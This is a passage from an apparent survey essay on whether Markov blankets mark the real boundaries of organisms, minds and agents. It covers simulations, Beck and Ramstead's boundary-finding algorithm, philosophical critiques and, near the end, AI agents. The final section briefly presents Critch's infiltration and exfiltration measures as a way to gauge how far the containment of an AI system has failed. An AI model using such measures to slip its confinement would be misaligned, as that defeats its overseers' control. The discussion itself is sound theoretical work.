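In a second test, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems, one group at a time, from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The cluster broke apart in all three cases, whereas without this intervention it kept its shape for the next 512 seconds. Friston sees this as evidence that the cluster maintains itself. He did not disable any external subsystems, so we cannot tell whether the cluster depended more on its blanket than on the subsystems outside it. Neither test checks whether the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket.

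In a later simulation, described in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) began with cells that already had blankets. Given prior beliefs about how they should influence one another, the cells arranged themselves into a larger structure with its own blanket. Palacios and colleagues stress that this requires the right sort of generative model and does not happen in every coupled system. The simulation addresses how a boundary might form, but not how to find one in data.

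### Grouping by coupling

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021), in *Parcels and particles*, extended the method used on the soup to recordings of brain activity. Their data came from one person who lay in a scanner and watched moving dots. They reduced the recordings to 1,024 states, each of which summarised a few millimetres of tissue, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated how strongly each state influenced every other. They ruled out links longer than 32 millimetres, except between matching places in the two hemispheres, and dropped nearly 60 per cent of the estimated links as redundant.
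2. They took the most densely connected state as internal and found its blanket with the same formula as in the soup. They set this group, which they call a particle, aside and repeated the search until they had assigned every state.
3. They discarded the internal states, summarised each particle's blanket by its slowest patterns of activity, and treated those patterns as the states of the next scale up.

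Repeating the procedure grouped the 1,024 states into 57 particles, then five, then one. The 57 particles roughly matched the areas that anatomists distinguish by their cell structure, and the five roughly matched the lobes. This agreement is less impressive because the limits on long links already favour compact particles with matching parts in the two hemispheres.

The groups also depend on choices that the data do not settle. The user decides how many internal states each particle has. Friston and colleagues chose one, so a particle in the visual cortex had one internal state and 73 blanket states. Particles found late in the search are formed from the states that remain, so a different order could give different groups. Friston and colleagues had intended the method as a practical tool for dividing up the brain. They report that the theory, including whether the division is unique, proved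 too involved for that, and present their results as a case study.

Both methods also fix the membership of each group, so a molecule in the soup keeps its label even if it later drifts away. Fixed membership is reasonable for brain tissue during a scanning session, but it does not suit anything that travels through a medium or replaces its parts.

### The grasshopper

In 2023 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that Markov blankets cannot represent the boundaries of agents, because agents move. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. It starts from a graph in which each node records the physical properties of one small region of space at one time. A blanket is then a fixed set of these nodes. We can draw one around an agent that stays still or moves along a predictable path, but an agent's path usually depends on what it meets, so a fixed set of nodes won't always surround it.

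*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the problem with a grasshopper. Suppose the world is a row of cells and the grasshopper is in cell 5. At the next moment it will be in cell 4 or cell 6, depending on what it senses. A boundary drawn around both cells for that moment will include one that contains only air, while a boundary that leaves either cell out may miss the grasshopper.

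Finding out which way the grasshopper went does not help, because conditional independence is a property of the model's probabilities, which cover both possibilities. We could instead build a model with one node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, but we would already have to know which parts of the world made up the grasshopper, so we would no longer need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, replied that the argument applies only to "structural" blankets, those made of nodes in the original graph. Under the definition of conditional independence, any random variable can serve as the blanket, including a function of many nodes. For the grasshopper, the blanket could be the light and temperature at its surface, wherever that surface is. This function uses different cells depending on which way the grasshopper hops, but it is still a single, well-defined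 variable. Demski accepted the point and no longer endorses the argument.

The reply shows that such a blanket is possible but doesn't explain how to find it. In an earlier comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post about protecting people's boundaries from AI systems, Wentworth said he had no full answer for how to specify where a moving thing is. Another commenter suggested starting from objects instead of regions of space, so that the grasshopper's position becomes one of its properties and a hop doesn't change its boundary. Someone replied by asking how an AI system would find these properties in the first place.

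Wentworth later raised the same worry about his own position. If we knew which function of the variables was the blanket, he said, we would presumably already know where the agent was. Demski disagreed, because knowing that the temperature and lighting of an animal's skin form a blanket does not tell us where the skin is. Demski seems right, but the description still uses the concept of skin, which raw physical data do not include.

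Demski's remaining concern is that a function of many nodes need not have a place in the causal graph, where arrows show whether a blanket node carries influence inwards or outwards. For example, the temperature at the grasshopper's surface can rise because the air has warmed up or because the grasshopper has hopped into the sun. The function has the same value in both cases, although only the second is something the grasshopper does. The distinction matters for any account of an agent's inputs and outputs, such as Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary.

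### Flames and cells

Flames are a simpler case of the problem of movement. Friston had argued that a candle flame has no blanket, because its gas streams away so quickly. Beck and Ramstead reply that this follows only if a blanket has to consist of the same matter from one moment to the next. On a burning fuse, we can take the boundary to be the point between the burned and unburned parts. This point moves along the fuse, although no piece of the fuse does. The boundary of a cell can likewise persist while molecules enter and leave it.

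The worked example is a fuse that obeys the ordinary heat equation, with the added condition that the temperature at the moving point must equal the ignition temperature. The solution then contains a heat source at that point, with the strength needed to keep the flame moving at a given speed. However, someone has to decide where the boundary is before doing this calculation, so it can only describe a flame that is already known.

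Including flames also makes blankets less useful for identifying living things. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that candles, pendulums, power grids and organisms may all fit such statistical descriptions. They therefore treat blankets as modelling tools. They would instead ask whether a system regenerates the constraints that keep it going, such as a cell's enzymes and membranes. A method that can follow a flame may follow a bacterium equally well, but on their view it cannot by itself show which of the two produces its own boundary.

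### An algorithm with labels that change

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm learns from data which parts of a system belong to the boundary at each moment. It starts from measurements at many points, which may be fixed positions or moving particles. The underlying model assumes that three small groups of hidden variables produce all these measurements. One group summarises the outside (η), one the boundary (b) and one the inside (μ). Each moment's values depend on the previous ones:

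η′ = A₁η + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃η + A₄b + A₅μ + noise

μ′ = A₆b + A₇μ + noise.

The prime marks the next time step, and the algorithm estimates the matrices A₁ to A₇. Each equation also has a constant, omitted here. Since μ does not appear in the first equation or η in the third, the hidden variables have sparse coupling by construction. The boundary may respond to both sides, so this is the weaker form of sparse coupling, which does not guarantee a path blanket.

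Each measurement point also has a label: external, blanket or internal. The label determines which group of hidden variables produces the measurement at that moment. A label can change over time, but it cannot switch directly between external and internal, so a molecule entering a cell would have to be part of the blanket for at least one time step. Each label can also have several "roles", so points with the same label need not look alike, and burned and unburned fuse can both be external.

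The labels, the hidden variables and the matrices are all unknown, so the algorithm estimates them by the variational method described earlier. It updates the labels while holding the rest fixed, then does the same for the hidden variables and the matrices, and repeats the cycle. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem, with 50 passes through the data each time.

They kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, which is the negative of variational free energy. The bound is higher when a model fits the data well and lower when the model is more complicated than the fit justifies. This free energy belongs to the researcher's model of the whole system, not to the object inside the boundary.

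### Four tests

The first test used a Newton's cradle with five hanging balls that just touch at rest. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with none, one, two or three balls pulled aside at the start, and also displaced every ball slightly at random. An older method with fixed membership, based on the forces between the balls, found a single object centred on the middle ball however the cradle was moving.

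The new algorithm found two main solutions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object and the stationary ones are the environment, whichever side the moving balls are on. A ball belongs to the boundary only during the brief collisions, so most of the time the boundary contains no balls. In the other solution, the stationary balls are the boundary, and a moving ball is part of the environment when it is on one side and part of the object when it is on the other.

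Beck and Ramstead say that these solutions match the two ways people see the cradle, as one pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. Both descriptions are sensible, but the object is different in each. In the first, the object moves from one end of the cradle to the other, though no single ball travels that far. In the second, it stays at one end.

The second test used 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. Beck and Ramstead varied the spacing of the fuel, the supply of oxygen and the ignition temperature, so that some flames moved steadily, some moved intermittently, and some went out. The data consisted of the fuel, oxygen and temperature at 200 positions at each of 800 times, so each flame required 160,000 labels.

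In the best solution, the object is the burning zone of the fuse, and the boundary is the zone's front and back edges. The burned and unburned parts of the fuse are both environment. In one example the flame goes out at about time 120, and the object disappears from the labels at the same time. This is the clearest success of the four, because the labels follow something that moves, changes its material and then stops existing.

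The hidden variables were less intuitive. The internal variable tracked the release of heat but had little relation to the flame's position, which the environment variable tracked best. In some runs, the object was instead the burned fuse behind the flame, with the burning zone as its boundary. Beck and Ramstead call this solution less sensible, and it had a lower evidence bound.

In the third test, the data were the three coordinates of a single point moving on the Lorenz attractor. The point circles within one of the attractor's two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The algorithm labelled the point as object near the left lobe, as environment near the right lobe and as boundary during the crossings. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a phase transition, in which one thing changes its identity.

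There is only one point here, so it has no inside to separate from an outside at any moment. The labels divide the point's history into periods with different behaviour. This could be useful to a scientist, but it differs from a boundary around a thing. It shows that the algorithm can report an object where nothing has a spatial boundary.

The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on how far apart they are. A disordered crowd of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating arms and the nucleus tightens. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

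Several of these objects are the same part at different stages. The simple membrane turns into the complex one, and the algorithm treats this as one object replacing another. The labels of eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept changing as the nucleus pulsed. None of the five objects is the whole cell. Beck and Ramstead had set up the test to find parts, so this is not a failure by their standard, but the test does not show whether the algorithm would find the boundary of an organism.

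In all four tests, Beck and Ramstead judged the labels by whether they seemed sensible. They did not compare the labels with an independent measure of where the boundary was, or measure how much the inside and the outside still depended on each other given the boundary.

They also say that the present version is not reliable for prediction. The hidden variables follow linear equations, so the model treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. The labels change at rates that do not depend on the hidden variables, so without new data the model's predictions of the labels soon become unreliable. Suppose that an internal point has a 10 per cent chance of joining the blanket at each time step, and that every other allowed change of label has the same chance. A point that is certainly internal now has a 35 per cent chance of being internal 30 steps later, close to the 33 per cent we would get by picking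 its label at random.

### What selects the object

The equations and the banned transitions put a boundary between the inside and the outside in every solution the algorithm considers. The search never tests whether this boundary is a Markov blanket. It compares many descriptions that all have the same sparse coupling and uses the evidence bound to select one.

Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates only "a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". They say that choosing one partition out of the many requires a further principle from outside the free energy principle, and they use parsimony. Good labels lead to a short description of the whole system that predicts its behaviour well. For example, calling a group of smaller particles a proton lets us predict how the group will interact with other things without following what happens inside it.

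In Friston's 2013 account, the blanket itself separated a living thing from its surroundings. In Beck and Ramstead's account, having a blanket is not enough to identify an object. The burning zone of a fuse and the burned section behind it can both have blankets, and the burning zone counts as the object because it gives a better description of the fuse. The blanket still requires everything that passes between the object and its environment to go through the boundary. But any method that favoured simple descriptions with separate, interacting parts might find much the same objects.

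Parsimony also depends on what we measure and which models we allow. Beck and Ramstead say that roles were essential for the fuse because burned and unburned fuse behave so differently. If each label had only one role, a single environment could not easily have covered both.

### Types of object

Once the boundary is known, Beck and Ramstead use it to define an object's type. Two objects are strongly equivalent if the paths of their boundaries have the same statistics, and weakly equivalent if only the steady-state distributions of their boundaries match. We could therefore replace everything inside an object without changing its type, as long as its boundary kept behaving the same way. For example, a mechanical thermostat and a digital one could be of the same type.

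The two-variable system described earlier, whose copies circle the centre at a rate c, shows how the two standards differ. Its steady state is the same round cloud for every c. If those two variables formed the boundary of an object, changing c would give a weakly equivalent object but not a strongly equivalent one, because the boundary would move differently over time.

Strong equivalence is close to how engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning classify systems. If we divide the boundary into sensory and active states, the statistics of its path determine the object's policy, which is how its actions depend on what it has sensed. Weak equivalence corresponds to earning the same average reward, if the reward depends only on what the object senses and does.

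The same statistics include how the environment responds to the object. Beck and Ramstead accept that their types are therefore specific to an environment. A thermostat moved to a colder house could change its type without a change in its mechanism, because its boundary would follow different paths. Anyone who wants to count it as the same thermostat would have to compare only its policy.

The definition also leaves out anything that does not affect the boundary. In the example of two ponds fed by a stream, the stream is the blanket, and neither pond influences it. The stream's path has the same statistics whatever the second pond is like, so a pond that drained twice as fast would be the same type of object.

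### Later approaches

Even an algorithm that needs no labels from its user starts with variables that someone has chosen. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) raises this problem for recordings of a simulated world. Naming a variable "player1_position" already assumes that it belongs to an agent, so a search that avoids this assumption would have to start from unlabelled numbers. Beck and Ramstead's tests do not name the agent in this way, but somebody still chose which quantities to record in each one.

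*Design, Cups, and Blankets* extends Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to product design. Its premise is that the original finds the boundary the data support most strongly, which may not be the one that makes an object work. The extended version adds a list of requirements, such as how hot the surface of a cup may get, and subtracts a penalty from the evidence bound for each requirement that a proposed boundary fails to meet. Each penalty's weight keeps rising while its requirement is unmet. Like the original, the extended version may settle on a local optimum rather than the best overall solution.

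The paper also introduces a gap score, which compares the best labelling with the runner-up before any requirements apply. The score is the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities given the data, so a gap of 2 means that the best labelling is about 7.4 times as probable as the next. A similar score would be useful alongside the four tests above, where it could show how much more probable one reading of Newton's cradle is than the other.

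In a simulated cup with 30 measurement points, the requirements for a teacup and for a travel mug produced the same boundary, with 6 points in the blanket and 13 inside. The requirements for an espresso cup produced a different boundary, with 11 points in the blanket and 6 inside. Requirements can change the boundary only if the resulting difference in penalties is larger than the gap. When the gap is close to zero, a small change in the requirements can move the boundary.

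## Whether the boundary is in the world or in the model

If the boundary of a cup can depend on what a designer wants from it, a Markov blanket may be a feature of someone's description rather than of the thing described. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that Friston's group and many philosophers have confused the two. The paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 35 commentaries.

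### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues use "Pearl blanket" for a Markov blanket in a statistical model and "Friston blanket" for a boundary in the world between an agent and its environment. A Pearl blanket saves a researcher work. In one of their examples, a network has 18 hidden variables, and updating the estimate of one requires only the six in its blanket instead of all 17 others.

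Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a set of variables is a Markov blanket depends on which other variables the model contains and how they depend on one another.
2. Researchers choose the variables and the level of detail to suit their purposes and their data. Brain scans, for example, cannot support a model of single neurons.
3. Where a blanket falls therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices.
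4. If an agent has a real boundary, its location does not depend on those choices.
5. A blanket in a model therefore shows where an agent ends only if we add an assumption about how the model corresponds to the world.

Friston's group can treat blankets as tools without this added assumption, but then they cannot draw conclusions about where organisms or minds end. If they treat blankets as real boundaries instead, their conclusions depend mostly on the assumption, which the success of Pearl's method in statistics does not support.

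Bruineberg and colleagues collect passages in which writers move from one use to the other. In *Multiscale integration*, for example, Ramstead and colleagues describe blankets as "a result of the system's dynamics", so that living systems draw their own boundaries, but later write of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens".

They find the same problem in Friston's simulated soup. He calculated the blanket from electrochemical influences alone, although the simulated molecules also push and pull on one another. Counting those forces would have added connections and could have changed the blanket. He then applied the resulting labels to the molecules themselves, as if the blanket were one of their properties.

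Bruineberg and colleagues trace the confusion to two research projects. In "inference with a model", a scientist outside a system uses a model to estimate what is going on inside it. Neuroscientists often assume that the brain does something similar with its own model of the world. The second project, "inference within a model", is the only one of the two that needs Friston blankets. Here the scientist models an agent and its environment together, and asks when one part of the model comes to infer the state of the other.

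They also suggest a modest reading of the soup, in which it demonstrates how a boundary could emerge in a highly simplified world but does not locate any boundaries in real organisms. Theoretical biologists have used the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, in this way.

### The knee-jerk reflex

Their main example is a doctor who taps a patient's knee with a hammer, making the leg kick. In their graph, the doctor's intention leads to the hammer blow, which activates neurons in the patient's spinal cord. The patient's intention leads to a motor command from the brain, which acts on the same neurons. These neurons move the leg, although somebody else could also move it with a kick.

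If we take the motor command as the internal state, Pearl's rule gives it a blanket containing its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons) and the child's other parent (the doctor's hammer), so the hammer is part of the patient's boundary. If we take the spinal neurons as internal instead, the hammer stays in the blanket and another person's kick joins it, because the kick also causes the leg's movement.

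An obvious objection is that the graph is too coarse, since the hammer affects the neurons only by stretching a muscle. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that however fine the graph, we can usually find a cause still closer to the neurons. They quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who follows this reasoning down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. We can see the effect by adding steps to the graph or removing them, keeping the motor command as the internal state:

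| Steps between the doctor's intention and the spinal neurons | Blanket member on the doctor's side |
|---|---|
| none | the doctor's intention |
| hammer | the hammer |
| hammer, muscle stretch | the muscle stretch |
| hammer, muscle stretch, nerve signal | the nerve signal |

All four graphs can correctly describe the same reflex, but in the coarsest one, part of the patient's boundary lies inside the doctor's head.

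Friston's rule for sensory and active states does not determine where the boundary lies. Even in the most detailed graph of the knee-jerk reflex, the sensory state can be the hammer, the muscle stretch or the nerve signal, with the spinal neurons as the active state, as long as we count every step between the chosen sensory state and the neurons as internal.

The blanket therefore depends on the variables we choose to describe the system. Once we have chosen them, though, whether some screen off others is a matter of fact, and data could prove us wrong. The example therefore counts more against a single privileged boundary than against real boundaries.

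### A boundary that affects nothing

In the knee example, every candidate at least lies on the route by which the doctor affects the patient. The two ponds fed by a stream, which is not a steady-state blanket between them, provide a harder case for a realist. Suppose that someone builds a tank beside the stream. It takes in a negligible trickle in proportion to the flow and drains at the same rate as the ponds, but receives no random kicks:

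dm/dt = −m + b.

The tank's level m equals the weighted total of past flow that links the two ponds, so the ponds are independent given m. Once we know m, the stream's present flow adds no information about either pond. The Markov boundary of the second pond is therefore the tank alone, and the stream now counts as outside even though it feeds the pond.

The ponds behave just as they did before, and the tank has no effect on them. A researcher who took snapshots of only the stream and the ponds would find no exact blanket between the ponds, while one who also recorded the tank would find an exact blanket in the wrong place.

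A rule based on direct influence gives a more sensible result, because the stream acts on the second pond and the tank doesn't. This gives a realist a reason to define boundaries by influence rather than by statistical independence alone. But the realist must still choose how finely to divide the route of influence, as the knee example shows.

### Replies in the commentaries

One commentator accepts that the mathematics does not yield a single boundary, but argues that no general theory of agents should be expected to provide one. On this view, the extra assumptions needed to find a boundary are not arbitrary, and needing them is no reason to regard blankets as mere tools. Similarly, Newton's law of gravitation does not determine how many planets the sun has, and astronomers must supply the masses and positions before they can predict an orbit.

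This is a good reply if we can check the assumptions independently, as astronomers can. For example, we can test which molecules pass through a cell's membrane. The reply works less well if we assume that an agent ends at its senses, since the blanket was supposed to establish that.

Another commentary places the important blankets in the agent's own model of itself and the world. To choose actions well, an agent has to distinguish what it observes from what it causes. If a light comes on in your house, you may infer that somebody is home, but not if you just turned it on yourself. Even rats respond differently to a light that signals food when they have switched it on by pressing a button. According to this commentary, active inference overlooks this difference, and an agent needs a model in which its own actions come from outside the system it is learning about.

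On this account, a blanket can be a fact about the agent without being its physical edge. It would show where the agent takes itself to end, and the agent can be wrong about that. People who have lost an arm sometimes continue to feel it, so the boundary in their model of themselves may include a limb that no longer exists.

Bruineberg and colleagues replied to the commentaries in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022). They organise them around whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what claims about the world their use commits us to, and what they can explain. They end by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

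### Realism without literalism

In *Nothing but a useful tool?*, Colombo (2022) reports that the published version of Bruineberg and colleagues' paper distinguishes literalism, realism and instrumentalism. Literalists hold that organisms actually have Markov blankets. Realists hold that blankets represent real boundaries, though perhaps imperfectly. Instrumentalists hold that blankets are only useful tools. According to Colombo, Bruineberg and colleagues criticise literalism and realism, and find instrumentalism less problematic but less interesting.

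Kiverstein and Kirchhoff reply in their commentary that this criticism commits a "literalist fallacy" by assuming that blankets can represent real boundaries only if organisms literally have blankets. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson extend this defence to the whole principle in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, arguing that differences between a model and its target are not a good reason to become an instrumentalist about the model.

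*Response to Karl Friston*, a blog post that defends the same view, compares the principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball that rolls down one slope will climb another to its starting height. The law holds in an idealised model without friction or air resistance, and people don't count that idealisation against Galileo.

The comparison weakens the objection that no organism has an exact blanket. But we know that friction keeps a real ball from reaching the ideal height, and we can bring it closer by smoothing the track. A defender of blankets would need a similar account of why a real boundary leaks and what would make it leak less. Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) raises a related difficulty by emphasising that living things are inherently unstable and persist only by continually remaking themselves. If so, their turnover of material is unlike friction, because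 an organism would die without it.

Idealisation also doesn't answer the argument from the choice of variables. We could treat any of the four blankets in the knee example as an idealised boundary, and the defence gives no reason to prefer one of them.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* separates three levels. At the mathematical level, a blanket is a pattern of conditional independence in a model. At the interpretive level, it is the physical boundary of a system. At the algorithmic level, it is whatever a procedure such as Beck and Ramstead's finds in data. The paper's calculations depend only on the mathematical and algorithmic levels, while the interpretive level justifies reading the result as a physical surface.

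This makes the additional assumption explicit, as Bruineberg and colleagues had asked. The assumption is also fairly harmless in design, because whoever makes the cup can put its surface where the model places it. When the data are completely uninformative, the designer's requirements alone determine the type of boundary, whereas a biologist cannot settle the boundary of a cell by setting requirements.

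### The Markov blanket trick

Vicente Raja and colleagues made a related criticism in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). The trick is that once a system has a blanket, the free energy principle allows us to describe it as inferring the causes of what it senses. In Ramstead's paraphrase, their argument has two premises:

1. If the free energy principle can describe a system, the system has a Markov blanket.
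2. Some interesting systems do not have Markov blankets.

The principle therefore cannot describe those systems. Ramstead agrees that the argument is valid and that the principle is essentially a modelling method, but he rejects the second premise because of the theorem about weak blankets in large systems.

Raja and colleagues doubt that the labels "internal" and "external" can capture every relation between a system and its surroundings. Ramstead suggests reading them as "tracking" and "tracked". On this reading, the state of your heart is external to the brain states that track it, even though your heart is inside your body. The labels then describe roles rather than places, so a blanket need not be near the organism's surface.

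Raja and colleagues also argue that the free energy principle is only one of several methods that would serve the same purpose. Their example is the maximum entropy principle, which selects the probability distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to what we already know. Ramstead replies that the two principles are equivalent, so a free-energy model is the best model of a system given our current knowledge. This is a strong claim for the method, but it concerns models and what their makers know, so it doesn't show that a blanket exists even when no one models the system.

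Ramstead argues separately for that conclusion. He holds that to be a physical thing is to be separable from one's surroundings, which in classical physics means being conditionally independent of them to some degree. This is a serious candidate for the assumption that connects models to the world. However, a liver cell, a liver and a whole animal are all separable to some degree, so the argument supports many real boundaries without identifying any of them as the edge of the agent.

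### Where a mind ends

Some of the most ambitious uses of blankets come from the dispute over the extended mind, which grew out of a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes addresses in a notebook he always carries. He relies on it as other people rely on their memories, so Clark and Chalmers argued that its entries are among his beliefs and that his mind extends beyond his body.

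Hohwy uses the Markov blanket to argue that the mind ends at the sensory receptors and the spinal cord, which he takes to be the limit of its evidence. In his account, once we know the states of this boundary and the system's prior expectations, causes further out do not help us predict the system's behaviour. The brain, he says, has to infer everything beyond the boundary, including the rest of the body, so it could not distinguish a real arm from an evil demon that produced the same sensations.

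He also raises three difficulties for the notebook:

- It is unclear that a notebook plays any part in minimising prediction error, the mismatch between what the brain predicts and what the senses deliver.
- Anyone who includes the notebook has to specify the new boundary, and show that the enlarged system minimises error about what lies beyond it over the long run.
- The notebook would be outside one boundary and inside another, which suggests two overlapping agents where we thought there was one.

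Clark responds to all three in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. A part can help a system survive without doing the same work as the rest. Some birds, for instance, swallow stones that grind up their food, though the stones are inert until the bird uses them. He answers the second difficulty by comparing the notebook to a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but belongs to the larger system that keeps the spider alive. The address in the notebook refers to a place outside both Otto and the notebook, so the enlarged system still has something external to infer.

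Clark answers the third difficulty by denying that an agent must have one fixed boundary. Spectacles are part of how their wearer gathers evidence, but once she has lost them, they are something in the world that she has to look for. Clark concludes that a persisting agent is a process that repeatedly rebuilds its boundaries. On his view, no blanket is privileged in itself, and the one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

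Clark recognises that this conclusion limits how much either side can use blankets to support its case. He describes an experiment in which people whose faces had been stiffened by Botox took longer to read sentences about emotional events. Facial movements apparently contribute to understanding, but they could be part of the thinking or only an input to it. Clark says that asking whether the face is inside or outside the mind's blanket merely restates the question, because an organism has many blankets and we would first have to decide which is the mind's.

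In *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein argue that an agent must keep its prediction errors low on average over the long run, relative to its type of body and its usual surroundings. They therefore place the blanket around the whole embodied agent and allow it to expand. A spider's web extends its sensory surface, so they draw the blanket around both the spider and the web. They put Otto's notebook inside his blanket because maintaining and consulting it helps keep his errors low. In an earlier paper, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, they claimed that blankets provide precise criteria for the boundaries of the mind without begging the question.

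But they include the web and the notebook because these are useful over the long run, not because they lie within a particular pattern of conditional independence. The steady-state definition gives an odd result for Otto. If the notebook is closed in his pocket and he has completely forgotten an address written in it, his brain carries no information about that address, so his senses and muscles separate his brain from the entry. If a woman has written down the same kind of entry but also remembers it, her brain and her notebook agree, and nothing she is currently sensing or doing accounts for the agreement. The test therefore separates the notebook only from Otto, the person who needs it.

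A test based on direct influence gives the same result for both people. The notebook affects each brain only through the senses, so it can lie outside the boundary. We can also draw a larger boundary around the person and the notebook, and everything further away will affect them only through that boundary. Both Hohwy's boundary and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's can pass the test, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

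Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, reach the same verdict about the dispute as a whole. They agree with Bruineberg and colleagues but take the criticism further, arguing that even once Pearl blankets are distinguished from Friston blankets, neither is enough to settle where the mind ends. The examples of Otto and the stiffened faces support their argument. Settling either case would require a theory of what makes a process mental, which a blanket does not supply.

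### What would count as evidence for a real boundary

Agreement between different models would be some evidence for realism. If researchers who measured different quantities at different scales kept finding a cell's boundary at its membrane, their choice of variables would be a poor explanation of the result. If the boundary is real, the dependence between inside and outside should also increase noticeably when we move the proposed boundary in either direction. A uniform fuse would fail this test because every stretch of it has a blanket.

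Intervening on the system would provide stronger evidence. Damming the stream would lower both ponds, but emptying the tank beside it would not change them. The interventions would therefore identify the stream, although the snapshots had suggested the tank. In an organism, damaging a real boundary should let the outside affect the inside by new routes, and should generally do more harm than similar damage elsewhere.

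A cell membrane might pass all these tests without showing that we needed the idea of a blanket, because biologists already regard the membrane as a boundary. A harder test would use a case where people disagree about the boundary, such as an ant colony or a spider with its web. Researchers could find a blanket in recordings of the colony's normal activity and use it to predict something they had not recorded, such as which kinds of damage the colony would repair. If these predictions were better than those based on the nest walls or the individual ants, a realist could reasonably claim that the blanket marks a boundary that exists independently of the model. An instrumentalist could still call the blanket a useful tool, but would have to explain why it predicted so well.

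## Where an AI agent ends

The blanket test is hard to apply to an ant colony partly because nobody knows all the ways one part of the colony affects another. Engineers can list most such interactions in software, so the test should be easier to apply to an AI agent.

### Observations in, actions out

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, starts with a boundary already in place. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and everything else belongs to the environment. If the observation reveals only part of the environment's state, researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. We can write the observation as the sensory state s, the action as the active state a, the agent's memory as μ and the environment as η. Then:

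- s depends on η
- a depends on s and μ
- the next μ depends on μ, s and a
- the next η depends on η and a.

In discrete steps, Friston's rule is that the interface is a path blanket if all influence between the agent and its environment passes through it, the two have independent sources of randomness, and we know the initial states.

The interface formed by an agent's observations and actions is generally not a steady-state Markov blanket, because the agent's memory can hold information about the environment that its present observation and action lack. For example, an agent can remember that the keys are in a drawer after the drawer is closed.

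The condition on initial states matters for a language model because the model has read a great deal about the world before its first observation. A model that learned about a programming library in training can predict how the library will behave without having used it during the task. The history of the task alone then does not separate the model from the library, so we have to extend the history back through training or treat what the model knew at the start as given.

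*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) fits such agents into the standard framework by making the choice of action depend on the model and its prompt, which can include memories and earlier reasoning. This definition places any memories in the prompt inside the agent.

### Critch's directed Markov blankets

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch offers a definition that allows for leaks. He divides the world into an environment, a boundary and an interior, which he calls the viscera. The boundary has a passive part, which the environment mainly controls, and an active part, which the viscera mainly control. The environment, passive part, active part and viscera correspond to the external, sensory, active and internal states, so we can keep the same symbols.

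Critch measures leakage with conditional mutual information. With a prime for the next time step,

infiltration = I(μ′, a′ ; η | μ, a, s)

exfiltration = I(η′, s′ ; μ | η, a, s).

Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the system's next internal and active states, beyond what the system's present state already provides. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the outward direction. Critch combines each quantity's values over time, for instance by taking the average or maximum. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect. He calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket", because the separation need not be exact and the inward and outward channels are distinct.

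Memory does not count as a leak under this definition, because the formula conditions on μ, which already includes what you remember about the keys. Infiltration therefore tests for sparse coupling rather than for a steady-state blanket. Unlike sparse coupling, it depends on the range of histories we consider. If nobody tampers with a system during the period we record, its infiltration can be zero even though tampering would be easy.

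The definition also requires the boundary and the viscera together to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going. Critch represents this process by a decision rule, which takes the system's internal, active and sensory states and gives probabilities for its next internal and active states. The rule does not take the environment's state as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. This requirement separates organisms from pebbles, though not cleanly, because a rule that leaves every state unchanged describes a pebble well.

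Critch developed the definition independently of Friston's mathematics and disagrees with the free energy principle on one point. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that organisms minimise anything, because many of them settle for what is good enough. In his view, they persist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

He also has practical uses in mind, such as containment, the problem of confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through specified output channels. An engineer could use exfiltration to measure how far the confinement has failed.

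### Boundaries in a computer and boundaries as ports

Two more recent papers define the boundary without referring to living things. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat the whole environment as a computation and the agent as a program running inside it. The environment consists of locations that each hold a symbol. The boundary of any finite set of locations is a set of locations whose present symbols, together with those of the finite set, completely determine the finite set's next symbols. Lewandowski and colleagues call the result a boundaried Markov process.

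One example is the Game of Life, whose black and white cells all follow the same rule. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, so the neighbours are its boundary. Predicting the cell two steps ahead takes the 24 cells around it, and ten steps ahead takes 440. The boundary grows with the number of steps because influences from further away have time to arrive. Critch's measure also depends on the time step. If an agent reads two web pages between recordings, the second page can look like infiltration because the recorded sensory state does not include it.

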